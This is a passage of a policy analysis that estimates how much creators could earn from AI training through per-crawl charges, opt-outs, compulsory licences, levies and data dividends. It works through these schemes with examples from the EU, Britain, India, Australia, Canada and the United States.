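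### Charging crawlers for access

Some companies have tried to charge crawlers for pages instead of just blocking them. Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the site can refuse and quote a price, using the web status code for "payment required". If the crawler's operator agrees, the site delivers the page, and Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site. Unlike the RSL Collective's licence terms, this scheme withholds the page until the operator agrees to pay.

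At one cent a page, a site would need 100,000 paid requests a year to earn $1,000. At the 2025 ratio of requests to referred visitors, OpenAI would have made that many requests to a site that received only 67 visitors a year from it. But developers fetch pages so often partly because the pages are free. If they had to pay, they could fetch each page once and keep a copy. An essayist with 300 articles online would then earn $3 from each developer, or $30 from ten.

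A news site does better because it keeps publishing. With 50 new articles a day and five paying developers, it would earn about $900 a year at the same price. Raising the price to ten cents would bring in about $9,000 if all five kept paying. That would give nine journalists $1,000 each, but a newsroom that publishes 50 articles a day employs far more than nine. Charging by the page is therefore most likely to help the owner of a specialist archive or database, whose pages can sell for much more than a few cents.

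### Have objections led to licences?

The timing of news deals fits the idea that refusing helps. Nearly half of the top news sites had blocked OpenAI by the end of 2023, and news publishers have signed more of the publicly known data deals than any other kind of seller. But these publishers could afford to sue and had plenty to sell, so they might have got their deals without blocking anyone. To find out whether blocking helped, we would need to compare similar publishers that did and didn't block.

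Most sites that object can't have been paid. If 10.6% of the top million sites fully block GPTBot, that is about 106,000 sites. Even if each of the roughly 280 licensing deals known by April 2026 was with a different one of these sites, fewer than 0.3% of them would have a deal. The true share could be higher, because one contract can cover many sites and some contracts are secret, but it would have to be many times higher for most of these sites to have been paid.

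EU law is unlikely to close this gap by forcing developers to buy. On November 19, 2026, Szpunar gave another opinion, on a Belgian law that sets up negotiations between press publishers and online services. He thought that countries may supervise these talks and require the services to share relevant information. But he said publishers must remain able to refuse permission or grant it for free, and either side must be free to leave without a contract, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

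Even successful negotiations might leave creators out. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in the Like Company case warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by multinationals, without resolving questions about creators' consent or how the revenue is shared.

### Britain's abandoned opt-out

The British government wanted to adopt the European approach. Britain's mining exception, in force since 2014, covers only non-commercial research, so a company generally needs permission to copy works there to train a commercial model. Ministers proposed a wider exception with an opt-out and consulted the public.

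Woodbridge and O'Hare report in *Dream Machine* (2026) that the consultation drew 11,514 responses. Of the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that used the online form, 88% wanted licensing to be the default rule and 3% supported the government's preferred opt-out. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they show that the plan had little support among those who cared most.

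In 2026 the British government gave up the opt-out as its preferred policy. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, called this a "Licensing-First pivot", which makes it sound more lucrative than it is. Under the existing law, British creators don't have to object to keep their rights, but developers aren't obliged to buy licences and can still train abroad.

### When a platform sells AI work too

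An opt-out could matter more on a platform that depends on its own contributors, such as a picture library with an image generator. In the model by Luo and colleagues, creators have the right to opt out, and paying them for AI training leads the platform to raise the price of human work.

The model has a stronger creator, a weaker creator, and customers whose tastes lie at different points between the two. Each customer values a creator's work less the further it is from her taste. The AI matches every taste exactly, but its quality depends on the creators whose work it trained on. Creators receive a fixed share of sales, and each has a cost of staying on the platform.

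In one of the paper's numerical examples, the creators' share is 30%. Scaled up to 1,000 customers, with the best match to the stronger creator worth $70 and to the weaker one $40, the results are:

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment and opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI work | None | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
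| Stronger creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's revenue | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's revenue | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |

Staying costs the weaker creator $516, exactly what she earns when the platform doesn't pay for training. When it does, she earns almost fifteen times that without selling anything, so the platform can price her work out of the market and still keep her data. The AI is no better or cheaper than before.

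Neither creator opts out, because withdrawing would cost her the AI revenue and win back no customers. The right to refuse doesn't set her pay, though. The model assumes that creators get 30%, so it can't show that an opt-out would lead a platform to offer that much. In this example, paying creators lowers the platform's profit from about $42,900 to $38,900, so it would not pay them without a legal requirement.

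Dividing the AI money by quality instead of equally would move about $2,100 from the weaker creator to the stronger one and leave prices unchanged. If the weaker creator's work added very little to the AI, her share might no longer cover her costs. As the AI improves, it displaces more human work, until neither creator sells anything and both live on training payments. If customers need a lot of effort to get what they want from the AI, however, the weaker creator regains some sales. Paying creators for training leaves customers worse off, because those who still buy human work pay more for it.

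Much of this depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues say the threat to withdraw it is weaker if the platform keeps permanent rights to work it already has. The threat is also weaker on a platform with thousands of similar contributors, so paying them for training would increase displacement less there than in the model.

The mechanism also works only if one company controls the prices of both human and AI work. A picture library does, and a music service that sold its own AI tracks might if it could set what listeners pay for human recordings. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, so paying novelists for training would give it no new way to make their books more expensive. The model also does not cover what happens to new work. A photographer with no customers may keep collecting training payments for old pictures, but whether she takes new ones depends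 on how much the platform pays for them.

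## Would a compulsory licence or a levy raise more?

Opting out earns a creator money only if a developer then wants to buy her work. Under a compulsory licence or a levy, the developer owes money by law, so it can't ignore the seller, as the largest developers have done with voluntary collective licences. How much creators get then depends mainly on the rate, the revenue it applies to and the number of people who share the money.

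### How payment becomes mandatory

Under a compulsory licence, a minister, tribunal or regulator sets the fee for training, and rightsholders can only claim a share of the money. Under a levy, a company that sells access to AI models pays a percentage of its sales into a fund, and nobody has to prove which works it copied. Several current proposals combine the two by charging a levy and protecting developers from copyright claims in return.

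A compulsory licence binds the rightsholder but doesn't always bind the user. A developer whose training counts as fair use could ignore it, as York University ignored Access Copyright's official tariff. To be sure of raising money, a law has to make payment a condition of selling AI models, whether or not the developer needs permission to train them.

An official fee can also become a ceiling. In 1909 the US Congress gave record makers a compulsory licence to record songs for two cents a copy, and it kept that rate until 1978. By then inflation had cut its value by more than 80%. Songwriters couldn't get more, because a record company could always use the legal rate, and many songwriters accepted less. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would keep up with prices, but developers would still have no reason to pay anyone more than the official rate for the uses it covers.

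The amount raised also depends on which revenue is counted. OpenAI's subscription income is easy to count, but Google shows AI answers beside its search results and earns its money from advertisers, so somebody has to decide how much of that income comes from the model. Counting only a narrow slice of revenue may raise very little. Publishers that supplied text for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, get half of its licence revenue, but Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* warns that this will be "50% of next to nothing" if the model can't compete.

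### What a 1% charge would pay

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of more than $50 billion, and both were growing fast. So $100 billion is a plausible round figure for all developers' current annual revenue from AI models.

A 1% charge on $100 billion comes to $1 billion. If the fund collects 80% of what developers owe, it has $800 million. Administration at 15% leaves $680 million, and if publishers, labels and other rightsholders take half, creators get $340 million. CISAC, the world federation of authors' societies, represents roughly five million creators through its members. Divided among that many people, the money comes to $68 each.

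The table keeps those three percentages and varies the other figures. The European row assumes that the EU accounts for a fifth of revenue and that two million creators share the money, which is roughly the number of artists and writers there. The music row uses the 30% that GEMA asked for, with guesses for revenue and the number of songwriters.

| Case | Revenue | Rate | Creators paid | Each receives |
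|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 billion | 1% | 5 million | $68 |
| Higher rate | $100 billion | 5% | 5 million | $340 |
| Higher revenue | $500 billion | 1% | 5 million | $340 |
| Fewer creators | $100 billion | 1% | 500,000 | $680 |
| Higher rate, fewer creators | $100 billion | 5% | 500,000 | $3,400 |
| EU only | $20 billion | 1% | 2 million | $34 |
| Music generators only | $1 billion | 30% | 1 million | $102 |

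Paying five million creators $1,000 each out of $100 billion would require a rate of 14.7%. Streaming services in Britain paid about the same share, 15%, for the rights in songs in 2021. But people pay Spotify to hear music, while many of those who pay for a chatbot want help with code or email. A 1% rate would pay $1,000 each to only 340,000 creators, leaving out most of those whose work the developers used.

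Having few buyers would make a levy easier to collect. A handful of large companies earn most of the revenue, so a fund could collect most of the money by auditing a dozen accounts, whereas photocopying societies have to collect from thousands of schools and offices.

### India's stalled licence

In December 2025 a committee led by India's industry department proposed a mandatory blanket licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and would owe royalties linked to their revenue. Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* notes that collecting societies would pay the money to registered rightsholders. Many freelance writers and illustrators have never registered anything, so they might get nothing until they did.

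The committee promised a second paper within two months. It had not prepared one by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Meanwhile, a court ruling made the licence harder to justify to developers. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles and wanted an order to stop the training while the case continued. On July 24, 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to grant one. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally held the training to be fair dealing and thought it would be "economically unviable" to build a language model that needed licences from many sources.

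A blanket licence would address the judge's practical concern, because a developer would make one payment instead of negotiating thousands of licences. But if training is already lawful, Parliament would have to charge developers for something they can do for free. The ruling is provisional and concerns one agency's articles, so other cases could be decided differently.

### Europe's levy proposals

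Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, called in 2026 for a levy on every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. He suggested 1% to 1.5% of revenue, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go into a European fund for new content and the cultural sectors, and that developers would no longer be liable for training on material available online. Companies could still sign private licences.

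Mistral would be buying legal protection cheaply. If the whole industry's European revenue were $20 billion, a 1.5% levy would raise $300 million a year. A fund for new content also needn't pay anyone for old work, so a novelist whose books trained the models might have to apply for a grant like anyone else.

Open Future, a European think tank that works on access to knowledge, drew up a more detailed plan, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), after consulting Mistral and others. A company that sold access to a model trained on publicly available content would owe a percentage of its EU revenue, wherever it had trained the model. Authors and performers would get a guaranteed share and couldn't sign away their claim to payment, which matters because publishers have often made authors hand over new rights in their next contract. Libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public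 broadcasters would also get a fixed share of the fund, which would leave less for creators.

The plan sets no rate. In exchange for the money, it would end opt-outs under Article 4 for publicly available works. It would not cover paywalled works or retrieval, so news publishers could go on selling both separately. But illustrators, who need open portfolios to attract clients, would have to choose between hiding their pictures and letting developers train on them for a share of the fund.

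The European Parliament has asked for new rules but not for a particular charge. Axel Voss, the German member who drafted its report, had suggested an interim flat fee of 5% to 7% of global revenue, which would pay each creator $340 to $476 in the worked example. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* objected that he hadn't specified whose revenue the fee applied to, or from which activity. The Parliament's resolution of March 10, 2026, which doesn't bind the Commission, called for a European register of the works used in training and of artists' opt-outs, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). The resolution aims for a working payment system but doesn't explain how to get one, according to Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing*.

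Only the European Commission can propose an EU law. Its consultation on AI and copyright was open to rightsholders, developers and others until November 3 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). On November 17, Germany and ten other countries called for new legislation (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). Three days later, fifteen countries were calling for it, including France, Poland and Spain (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026).

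On December 3 thirteen EU countries asked the Commission to consider a legal right to payment for creators whose works AI developers use, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Germany again took the initiative, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). EU laws of this kind normally need the support of at least fifteen countries with 65% of the population, so thirteen is not yet enough. The Commission has not published a draft.

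On November 24 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators and rightsholders to get paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, points out that the committee didn't explain how payment would work. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. The recommendation covers companies that train language models in Australia, and OpenAI has said it can't build a training centre there under current law. A rule limited to local training might therefore collect almost nothing.

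### A model of who gains

None of these proposals comes with an estimate of what creators would keep. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, compares four regimes in one mathematical model. It starts from the value of AI to its users:

A = σᵞ × D × μᵐ

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may train on. μ is the flow of new works divided by the flow needed to replace outdated ones, capped at 1. The exponent γ sets how much missing works reduce A, and the exponent m sets how much outdated works reduce it. For example, if m is 0.5 and creators supply 80% of the new works needed, A falls by about 11%.

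Peukert assumes that creators produce less when developers use their work for free. He cites four studies of stock-photo platforms, three of which found that supply fell by about a fifth after AI arrived or after the platform released pictures for AI use. None of them could show whether creators were reacting to lost income or to something else. Some photographers upload free pictures to get noticed, and a small royalty may not bring them back.

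In the model, developers pay a percentage of their revenue as a royalty, which pays creators to make the missing works. Once enough new works arrive, μ reaches 1, and a higher royalty adds nothing to the value of AI but raises prices for users and costs more to administer. The best rate for society is therefore the lowest one that restores the flow of new work. Peukert used figures from other studies where he could find them, and stresses that the results are illustrations, not policy advice.

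| Regime | Total gain a year | Creators' gain, after the cost of making extra works |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence, rate best for society | $98.8 billion | $0.003 billion |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Free use, no opt-out | $79.8 billion | 0 |
| Free use with opt-out | $73.9 billion | 0 |
| Licensing market, terms best for creators | $63.6 billion | $43.0 billion |

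Free use with an opt-out ranks last among the realistic regimes because it takes works away from developers without paying for new ones. The compulsory licence ranks first, mostly because users gain $96.7 billion under it, against $54.9 billion in the licensing market. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, but they spend almost all of it making extra works and keep $3 million. Peukert intends this result, because he wants to keep new work coming and thinks that paying for existing works matters less. An authority that followed his advice would set the rate as low as it could.

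Creators do far better in his licensing market, gaining $32.2 billion, but the royalty rate behind that gain is not believable as a forecast. In the model, royalties divided by developers' profits equal r ÷ (1 − r), where r is the royalty rate. Creators' gain and developers' profits of $1.3 billion therefore imply a rate of at least 96% of revenue. The model also sets one royalty for all creators, as if they bargained together. In the actual market, creators mostly sell separately and have earned much less.

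By the same arithmetic, the compulsory royalty is about 49%, which is high, although Peukert describes it as modest. The rate is high because the simulated developers earn only about $4.5 billion a year. If restoring the flow still cost $2.2 billion, that would be 2.2% of $100 billion. In the worked example, a 2.2% charge would pay each creator about $150.

Peukert also tests what happens if the authority sets the wrong rate. A rate slightly too high does little damage, because users pay a bit more and the works still get made. The damage is greater if the rate is slightly too low, because too few new works get made and AI loses value. He therefore advises authorities to err on the high side, and this part of his advice helps creators most.

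The compulsory licence has less of an advantage when it is expensive to administer, when works are expensive to create, or when few developers compete. In a concentrated market, the same royalty does more harm to users, and the best rate can fall close to zero. The simulation's results imply a competition level of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect competition. The real figure is probably lower because three developers take most of what businesses spend on language models, though they may still compete hard on price. Having fewer developers would therefore weaken both the case for a high royalty and creators' ability to bargain for one.

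### Tapes, discs and phones

Device levies already charge an industry without its consent. West Germany introduced one on recording equipment in 1965, because people were taping music at home and nobody could collect payment from each household. Many European countries followed, and some now charge for phones and memory cards. France's levy raises roughly €250 million a year. French law reserves a quarter of it for cultural projects and divides the rest among authors, performers and producers. At the revenue assumed above, a 1% AI levy would raise less across the whole EU than France alone collects from devices.

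The American levy raised far less. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 charged 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on blank digital media. It gave about 45% of the money directly to songwriters and performers, close to the half assumed in the worked example. But the act covered only equipment made mainly for recording music, so it left out ordinary computers. When the record industry tried to block the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act didn't cover the player because it copied files from a computer. Listeners moved to devices the levy didn't cover, and it never raised more than a few million dollars a year.

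Spain's experience shows that the amount rightsholders receive can depend heavily on who pays. Its device levy raised about €115 million in 2011. The government then abolished the levy and instead paid rightsholders about €5 million a year from its own budget. The EU's highest court ruled against the new system in 2016 because taxpayers in general paid for it, not just the people who made copies. Spain brought the levy back in 2017. A fund with its own source of income is harder to cut than an annual grant, but a government can still abolish it.

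The American failure is a reason not to name a technology in a law on AI. A charge on "chatbots" could miss an assistant that a company builds into its accounting software. A charge on revenue from any product that uses a trained model would cover it, but the dispute would then be over how much of the software's price is due to the model.

### Google paid and Meta dropped news

Australia passed a law in 2021 to make platforms pay for news under threat of arbitration. The government could designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with news companies. If the talks failed, arbitrators would choose one side's final offer. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week, and the government softened the law. Google and Facebook then signed more than thirty deals, worth an estimated A$200 million to A$250 million a year in total, and the government never designated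 a platform.

The platforms chose whom to pay. Large companies such as News Corp, Nine and Seven got deals, and the public broadcaster ABC used its money to hire regional journalists. Facebook refused to deal with SBS, the other public broadcaster, or with The Conversation. Reporters had no direct claim on the money, though it kept some of them employed.

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian news publishers, which had been worth an estimated A$70 million a year. That June, Nine announced up to 200 job cuts and blamed them partly on the loss of Meta's payments. The government responded in December 2024 with a plan to charge large platforms whether or not they carried news, and to reduce the charge for those that made deals with publishers. This comes much closer to a levy, because a platform could no longer avoid paying by dropping news.

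Canada's Online News Act of 2023 covered platforms that made news available. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August and has paid nothing under the act. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, less than the roughly C$172 million the government had estimated using its formula. At most 30% of the money goes to private broadcasters and 7% to the CBC. Newspapers and online outlets share the rest according to how many journalists they employ, so a publisher that cuts journalists gets less.

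Spain had already tried a stricter version, a 2014 law that required news aggregators to pay publishers a fee that publishers could not waive. Google closed Google News there and reopened it in 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate for themselves.

If a developer owed money only for using a country's works, it could copy Meta's response by filtering out Canadian books, for example, and lose very little. If it owed money for selling models in Canada, it could avoid paying only by leaving, and few developers would give up a market to save 1% of their sales there. A developer might still delay new products, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some Llama models from the EU over regulation. A much higher rate, or several countries' charges added together, would make leaving more attractive.

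### Can developers escape by training abroad?

Developers can choose where to copy, and the Indian case is testing whether one country's copyright law can apply to training done abroad. Justice Bansal held that Indian law applied to OpenAI because it had accessed ANI's articles from India. OpenAI is appealing against this finding, arguing that access alone doesn't infringe copyright and that the training happened on servers abroad. The Delhi High Court was due to hear the appeal on December 5, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). If OpenAI wins, a compulsory licence that depends on copying in India might not cover the largest developers.

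The EU's highest court may not settle soon whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, either. Szpunar (2026) discusses this in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, on the Google case, but he puts it among the hypothetical matters that the judges don't need to decide.

A charge on local sales avoids the problem. Governments already tax foreign companies on what they sell, and Mistral and Open Future both propose a charge triggered by sales in Europe. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes something similar for Britain, where developers would have to pay and open their records to auditors as a condition of selling there. But each country can charge only its own share of revenue, so a small country with many writers would collect very little unless other countries' funds paid its writers too.

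### Treaties and trade

Under the Berne Convention, an exception to copyright must pass the three-step test, which limits exceptions to "special cases". Wolters Kluwer doubts that a statutory licence covering almost every work could count as one. Szpunar thinks the EU's free exception passes the test, but that exception lets rightsholders object. A compulsory licence wouldn't, although it would harm them less in another way, by paying them. Governments could reduce the risk of failing the test by letting a collecting society refuse a licence on its members' behalf, though that would bring back the bargaining problem.

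Berne also requires countries to treat foreign authors no worse than their own. If a European levy counts as a copyright payment, American and Japanese writers can claim on the fund, and each European's share shrinks. A levy outside copyright law could pay only Europeans, but it would then look much more like a tax on American companies for the benefit of European artists.

The United States has forced at least one country to drop a similar tax. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large digital companies, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Most of the developers an AI levy would charge are American. A levy that also paid American authors would be easier to defend in Washington, but the US government has sided with developers on fair use and may not be persuaded.

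### Losing the right to refuse

European Business Magazine compares Mistral's plan to a compulsory purchase order because creators could no longer negotiate or refuse. The owner of one ordinary novel or stock photograph would lose little income, but a news group or major record label would lose real bargaining power. Rightsholders have so far opposed levy proposals.

Peukert openly accepts this drawback. He argues that each owner who withdraws a work ignores the loss to everyone who uses AI, and that weaker bargaining power for rightsholders is good for society as a whole. In his simulation, giving them full bargaining power instead of a well-set royalty costs $35 billion a year. Because his argument is about total gains, a painter who objects to AI on principle has no reason to accept it.

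In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) instead propose a new exclusive right over AI training. Developers would need permission even where copying is now fair use, and they expect markets to produce a fair share of revenue for creators. The right would settle the legal question in creators' favour, but it would not strengthen the weak bargaining position of a creator who sells alone.

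A government could make payment mandatory and keep a right to object. Objectors would give up their share of the fund, but developers would pay the same percentage however many people objected. Unlike Article 4, this would pay the people who never object. It would need a reliable register of objections, which Europe still lacks.

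## Would a data dividend pay creators?

Unlike a levy for rightsholders, a data dividend goes to a whole population or user base, so a novelist gets the same as anyone else. But the idea began as a plan to pay each person for their own contribution.

### From wages for data to a public dividend

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that companies should pay people for the data they put online, including creative work. Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, both then at Microsoft, developed the idea with Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They argued that technology companies treat data as a free by-product of people's browsing and should treat it as work instead.

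The paper attributes low pay for data partly to monopsony. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the supply of work responded weakly to pay, with an elasticity well below 1. The elasticity was lower still in a Microsoft programme that gave people loyalty points for Bing searches. At an elasticity of 0.25, a single buyer would pay a fifth of what the data are worth.

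Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner made the same case in *Radical Markets* (2018). Supporters have suggested that a household of four could eventually earn about $20,000 a year if AI becomes a large part of the economy and pays data suppliers much as other industries pay workers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that one person's data add too little to a model to earn much. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues expected the value of extra data to fall slowly, or even to rise, because models need a lot of data before they can do harder tasks. But if the value rises, paying each person what their data add would cost more than all the data are worth. Suppose 100 people's data are worth $100 together, and value grows with the square of the number of people. Removing one person's data would lower the total by about $2, but paying everyone $2 would cost $200.

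Politicians took up the idea in 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told legislators that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data", according to the digital rights group EFF. StateScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner had suggested giving consumers up to 25% of the value of their data. The nonprofit Common Sense Media was looking for a legislator to sponsor a bill, according to StateScoop, but California never enacted one.

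By 2020 some supporters had given up on individual payments. The California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) proposed taxing companies' Californian revenue, at rates that would rise with the number of users whose data they held. The state would spend the money on services such as education, or on savings accounts for newborns. The group argued that data become valuable only when combined, and it feared that poor people would have to sell their privacy to make ends meet. It didn't specify the tax rates, so we can't tell how much the plan would have raised.

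### What users can sell

Platforms could pay their own users, but the sums would be tiny. Google pays Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and Reddit had about 73 million daily users when the deal began. If Reddit had passed on all the money, each daily user would have received about 82 cents a year, or about 20 cents at Warner's rate of 25%.

A data union would bargain on users' behalf. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues imagined a union that controlled a platform's access to its members' data and could cut off that access in a strike. Members of a social network might also press their friends not to break the strike. The working group proposed something similar, cooperatives with a legal duty to act in their members' interests.

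Attempts to sell people's data for them have earned little. In 2014 Datacoup, a New York startup, offered people about $8 a month for access to their social media and payment card data. It later closed. In 2020 the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang launched the Data Dividend Project to bargain with technology companies, but it appears never to have won a payment from a large platform. In 2024 Vana, a company co-founded by Anna Kazlauskas (one of the two researchers who counted training-data deals), invited Reddit users to pool copies of their posts and sell them together, and more than 100,000 joined. Reddit objected, and Vana has not announced a sale close to the size of Google's deal.

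These groups had less power than the union in the 2018 paper because they couldn't cut off access to the platform's own copy of the data. Google had no reason to buy posts from Reddit users when it could get all of them from Reddit. Coalitions of professional writers or artists at least hold some material that no platform can sell without them.

### Dividing the money by contribution

If a fund paid people according to how much their data helped, small technical choices would determine who got the money. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated such payments in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, using ten public datasets on subjects such as medical patients, loan applicants and product reviews. They trained models to classify the examples and used influence functions to estimate how much each one had helped.

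Some examples make a model worse, but nobody can receive a negative payment, so the researchers needed a rule for converting the estimates into payments. The hypothetical case below divides $100 among five people under three of the rules they tried.

| Effect of the person's data on the model | Shift: subtract the lowest score from all | Clipping: pay only for help | Absolute value: pay for any effect |
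|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | $0 | $0 | $67 |
| −1 | $21 | $0 | $8 |
| 0 | $24 | $0 | $0 |
| +1 | $26 | $33 | $8 |
| +2 | $29 | $67 | $17 |

The researchers measured inequality in the payments with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. When each person supplied one example, the shift rule produced nearly equal payments. The clipping and absolute-value rules pushed the index to around 80 in some cases, about twice its level for American incomes. In a dataset on people's incomes, the absolute-value rule paid the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

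Payments for product reviews were unequal even under the shift rule, because a few people had written most of the reviews. Combining the scores for each person's reviews before applying the rule lowered the index to 1.6 or less. This would be fair in one sense, but it would pay a prolific reviewer about as much as someone who had written one review.

The simulated models were also far simpler than a chatbot. For the simplest type, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the results of retraining, but for a small neural network they correlated at only 0.24. Payments based on such estimates for a large language model might therefore mostly reflect noise.

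### Alaska's dividend

An equal payment to everyone needs no such estimates, and Alaska already makes one. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and other mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The fund invests the money, and the state has paid residents a dividend since 1982. In 2025 about 600,000 people received $1,000 each.

The payment depends on politics as well as on the fund's income. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend by about half to protect the state budget, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. The fund now holds more than $80 billion, over $100,000 for each resident. The state withdraws about 5% a year and spends less than a fifth of that on dividends. Most of the rest pays for public services.

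Alaska has a simpler claim to its oil than a government has to training data. The state owns the land that most of the oil comes from, and no resident made any of it. Training data includes books that individual authors wrote, and those authors or their publishers hold the copyrights.

### The new proposals

In 2021 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and that landowners pay a similar tax. He estimated that within a decade every adult would get about $13,500 a year. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) revives the idea as a Public Wealth Fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July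 2026 that Altman had offered 5% of OpenAI's shares to such a fund.

In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested a different tax of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund that technology companies would pay into. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes it as money for workers, infrastructure and the environment, not for cheques to everyone. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), an essay by a member of Parliament, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

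The largest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the biggest AI companies (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). The idea of taxing AI companies in shares came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. They count the appropriation of copyrighted work among the harms the tax would address (Windfall Trust, *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*).

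Sanders has an unlikely ally in President Trump, who said that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Vice President JD Vance later said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware. Congress has not passed the bill.

The table compares three of these proposals, assuming that 342 million Americans would share the money and that a fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. The last column divides the same sum among the roughly 2.5 million Americans whose main job is in the arts, including designers and architects. The row for Amodei's tax uses the earlier round figure of $100 billion for all developers' revenue, which is more than the United States alone could tax.

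| Proposal | Money paid out a year | Per American | If only creators shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders: half of the largest AI companies, worth $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $140,000 |
| Altman: 5% of OpenAI, valued at $850 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | $850 |
| Amodei: 3% of $100 billion in revenue | $3 billion | $9 | $1,200 |

Of the three plans, only Sanders's gives each person $1,000, because it takes a half stake in the companies. But those payments total $350 billion a year, three and a half times the revenue assumed for the whole industry, so developers couldn't cover them from current sales. The fund would have to sell about 5% of its shares every year, bringing in more than four times what Anthropic raised in its record stock-market listing. It could keep selling at that rate only while share prices rose fast enough to replace the value of what it sold, and it would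 have nothing left for the health care and education that Sanders hopes it will eventually pay for.

Governments could also invest the money instead of paying it out. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that paying a levy out to households immediately reduces inequality most, while saving it builds public ownership but reduces inequality less in the near term. A creator who needs to pay this year's rent would prefer the immediate payment.

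### What creators would gain and lose

Like a levy, a tax-funded dividend doesn't depend on bargaining with a few large buyers. Faivre and Cen add that a tax doesn't require agreement on whether training is fair use, and that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority. The money also goes directly to people, so a publisher can't take half of it or claim it by mistake.

But a dividend wouldn't tie creators' pay to their work. An illustrator who has lost $20,000 of commissions to image generators would get the same $1,020 as someone who has lost nothing. A French novelist whose books trained the same models would get nothing from an American fund. A dividend also wouldn't reward anyone for writing another book, though it might give some people the time to write one.

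The California Data Dividends Working Group favors treating everyone equally, arguing that data are a collective good and that paying for individual contributions would create new inequalities. Sanders argues similarly, calling AI the product of humanity's collective knowledge and "the creative work of tens of millions of people". This argument is more convincing for forum posts and clicks than for novels, whose authors are identifiable and hold legal rights to their work.

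Most creators would also gain little from having their own fund instead of an equal payment to everyone, unless the fund divided the money more evenly than the market does. The top 10% of artists receive about 98% of British music streams. If a fund shared Amodei's $3 billion among creators alone in the same proportions, the other 90% would get an average of about $27 each. A universal dividend would pay $9 a person, or about $26 to a creator's family of three.

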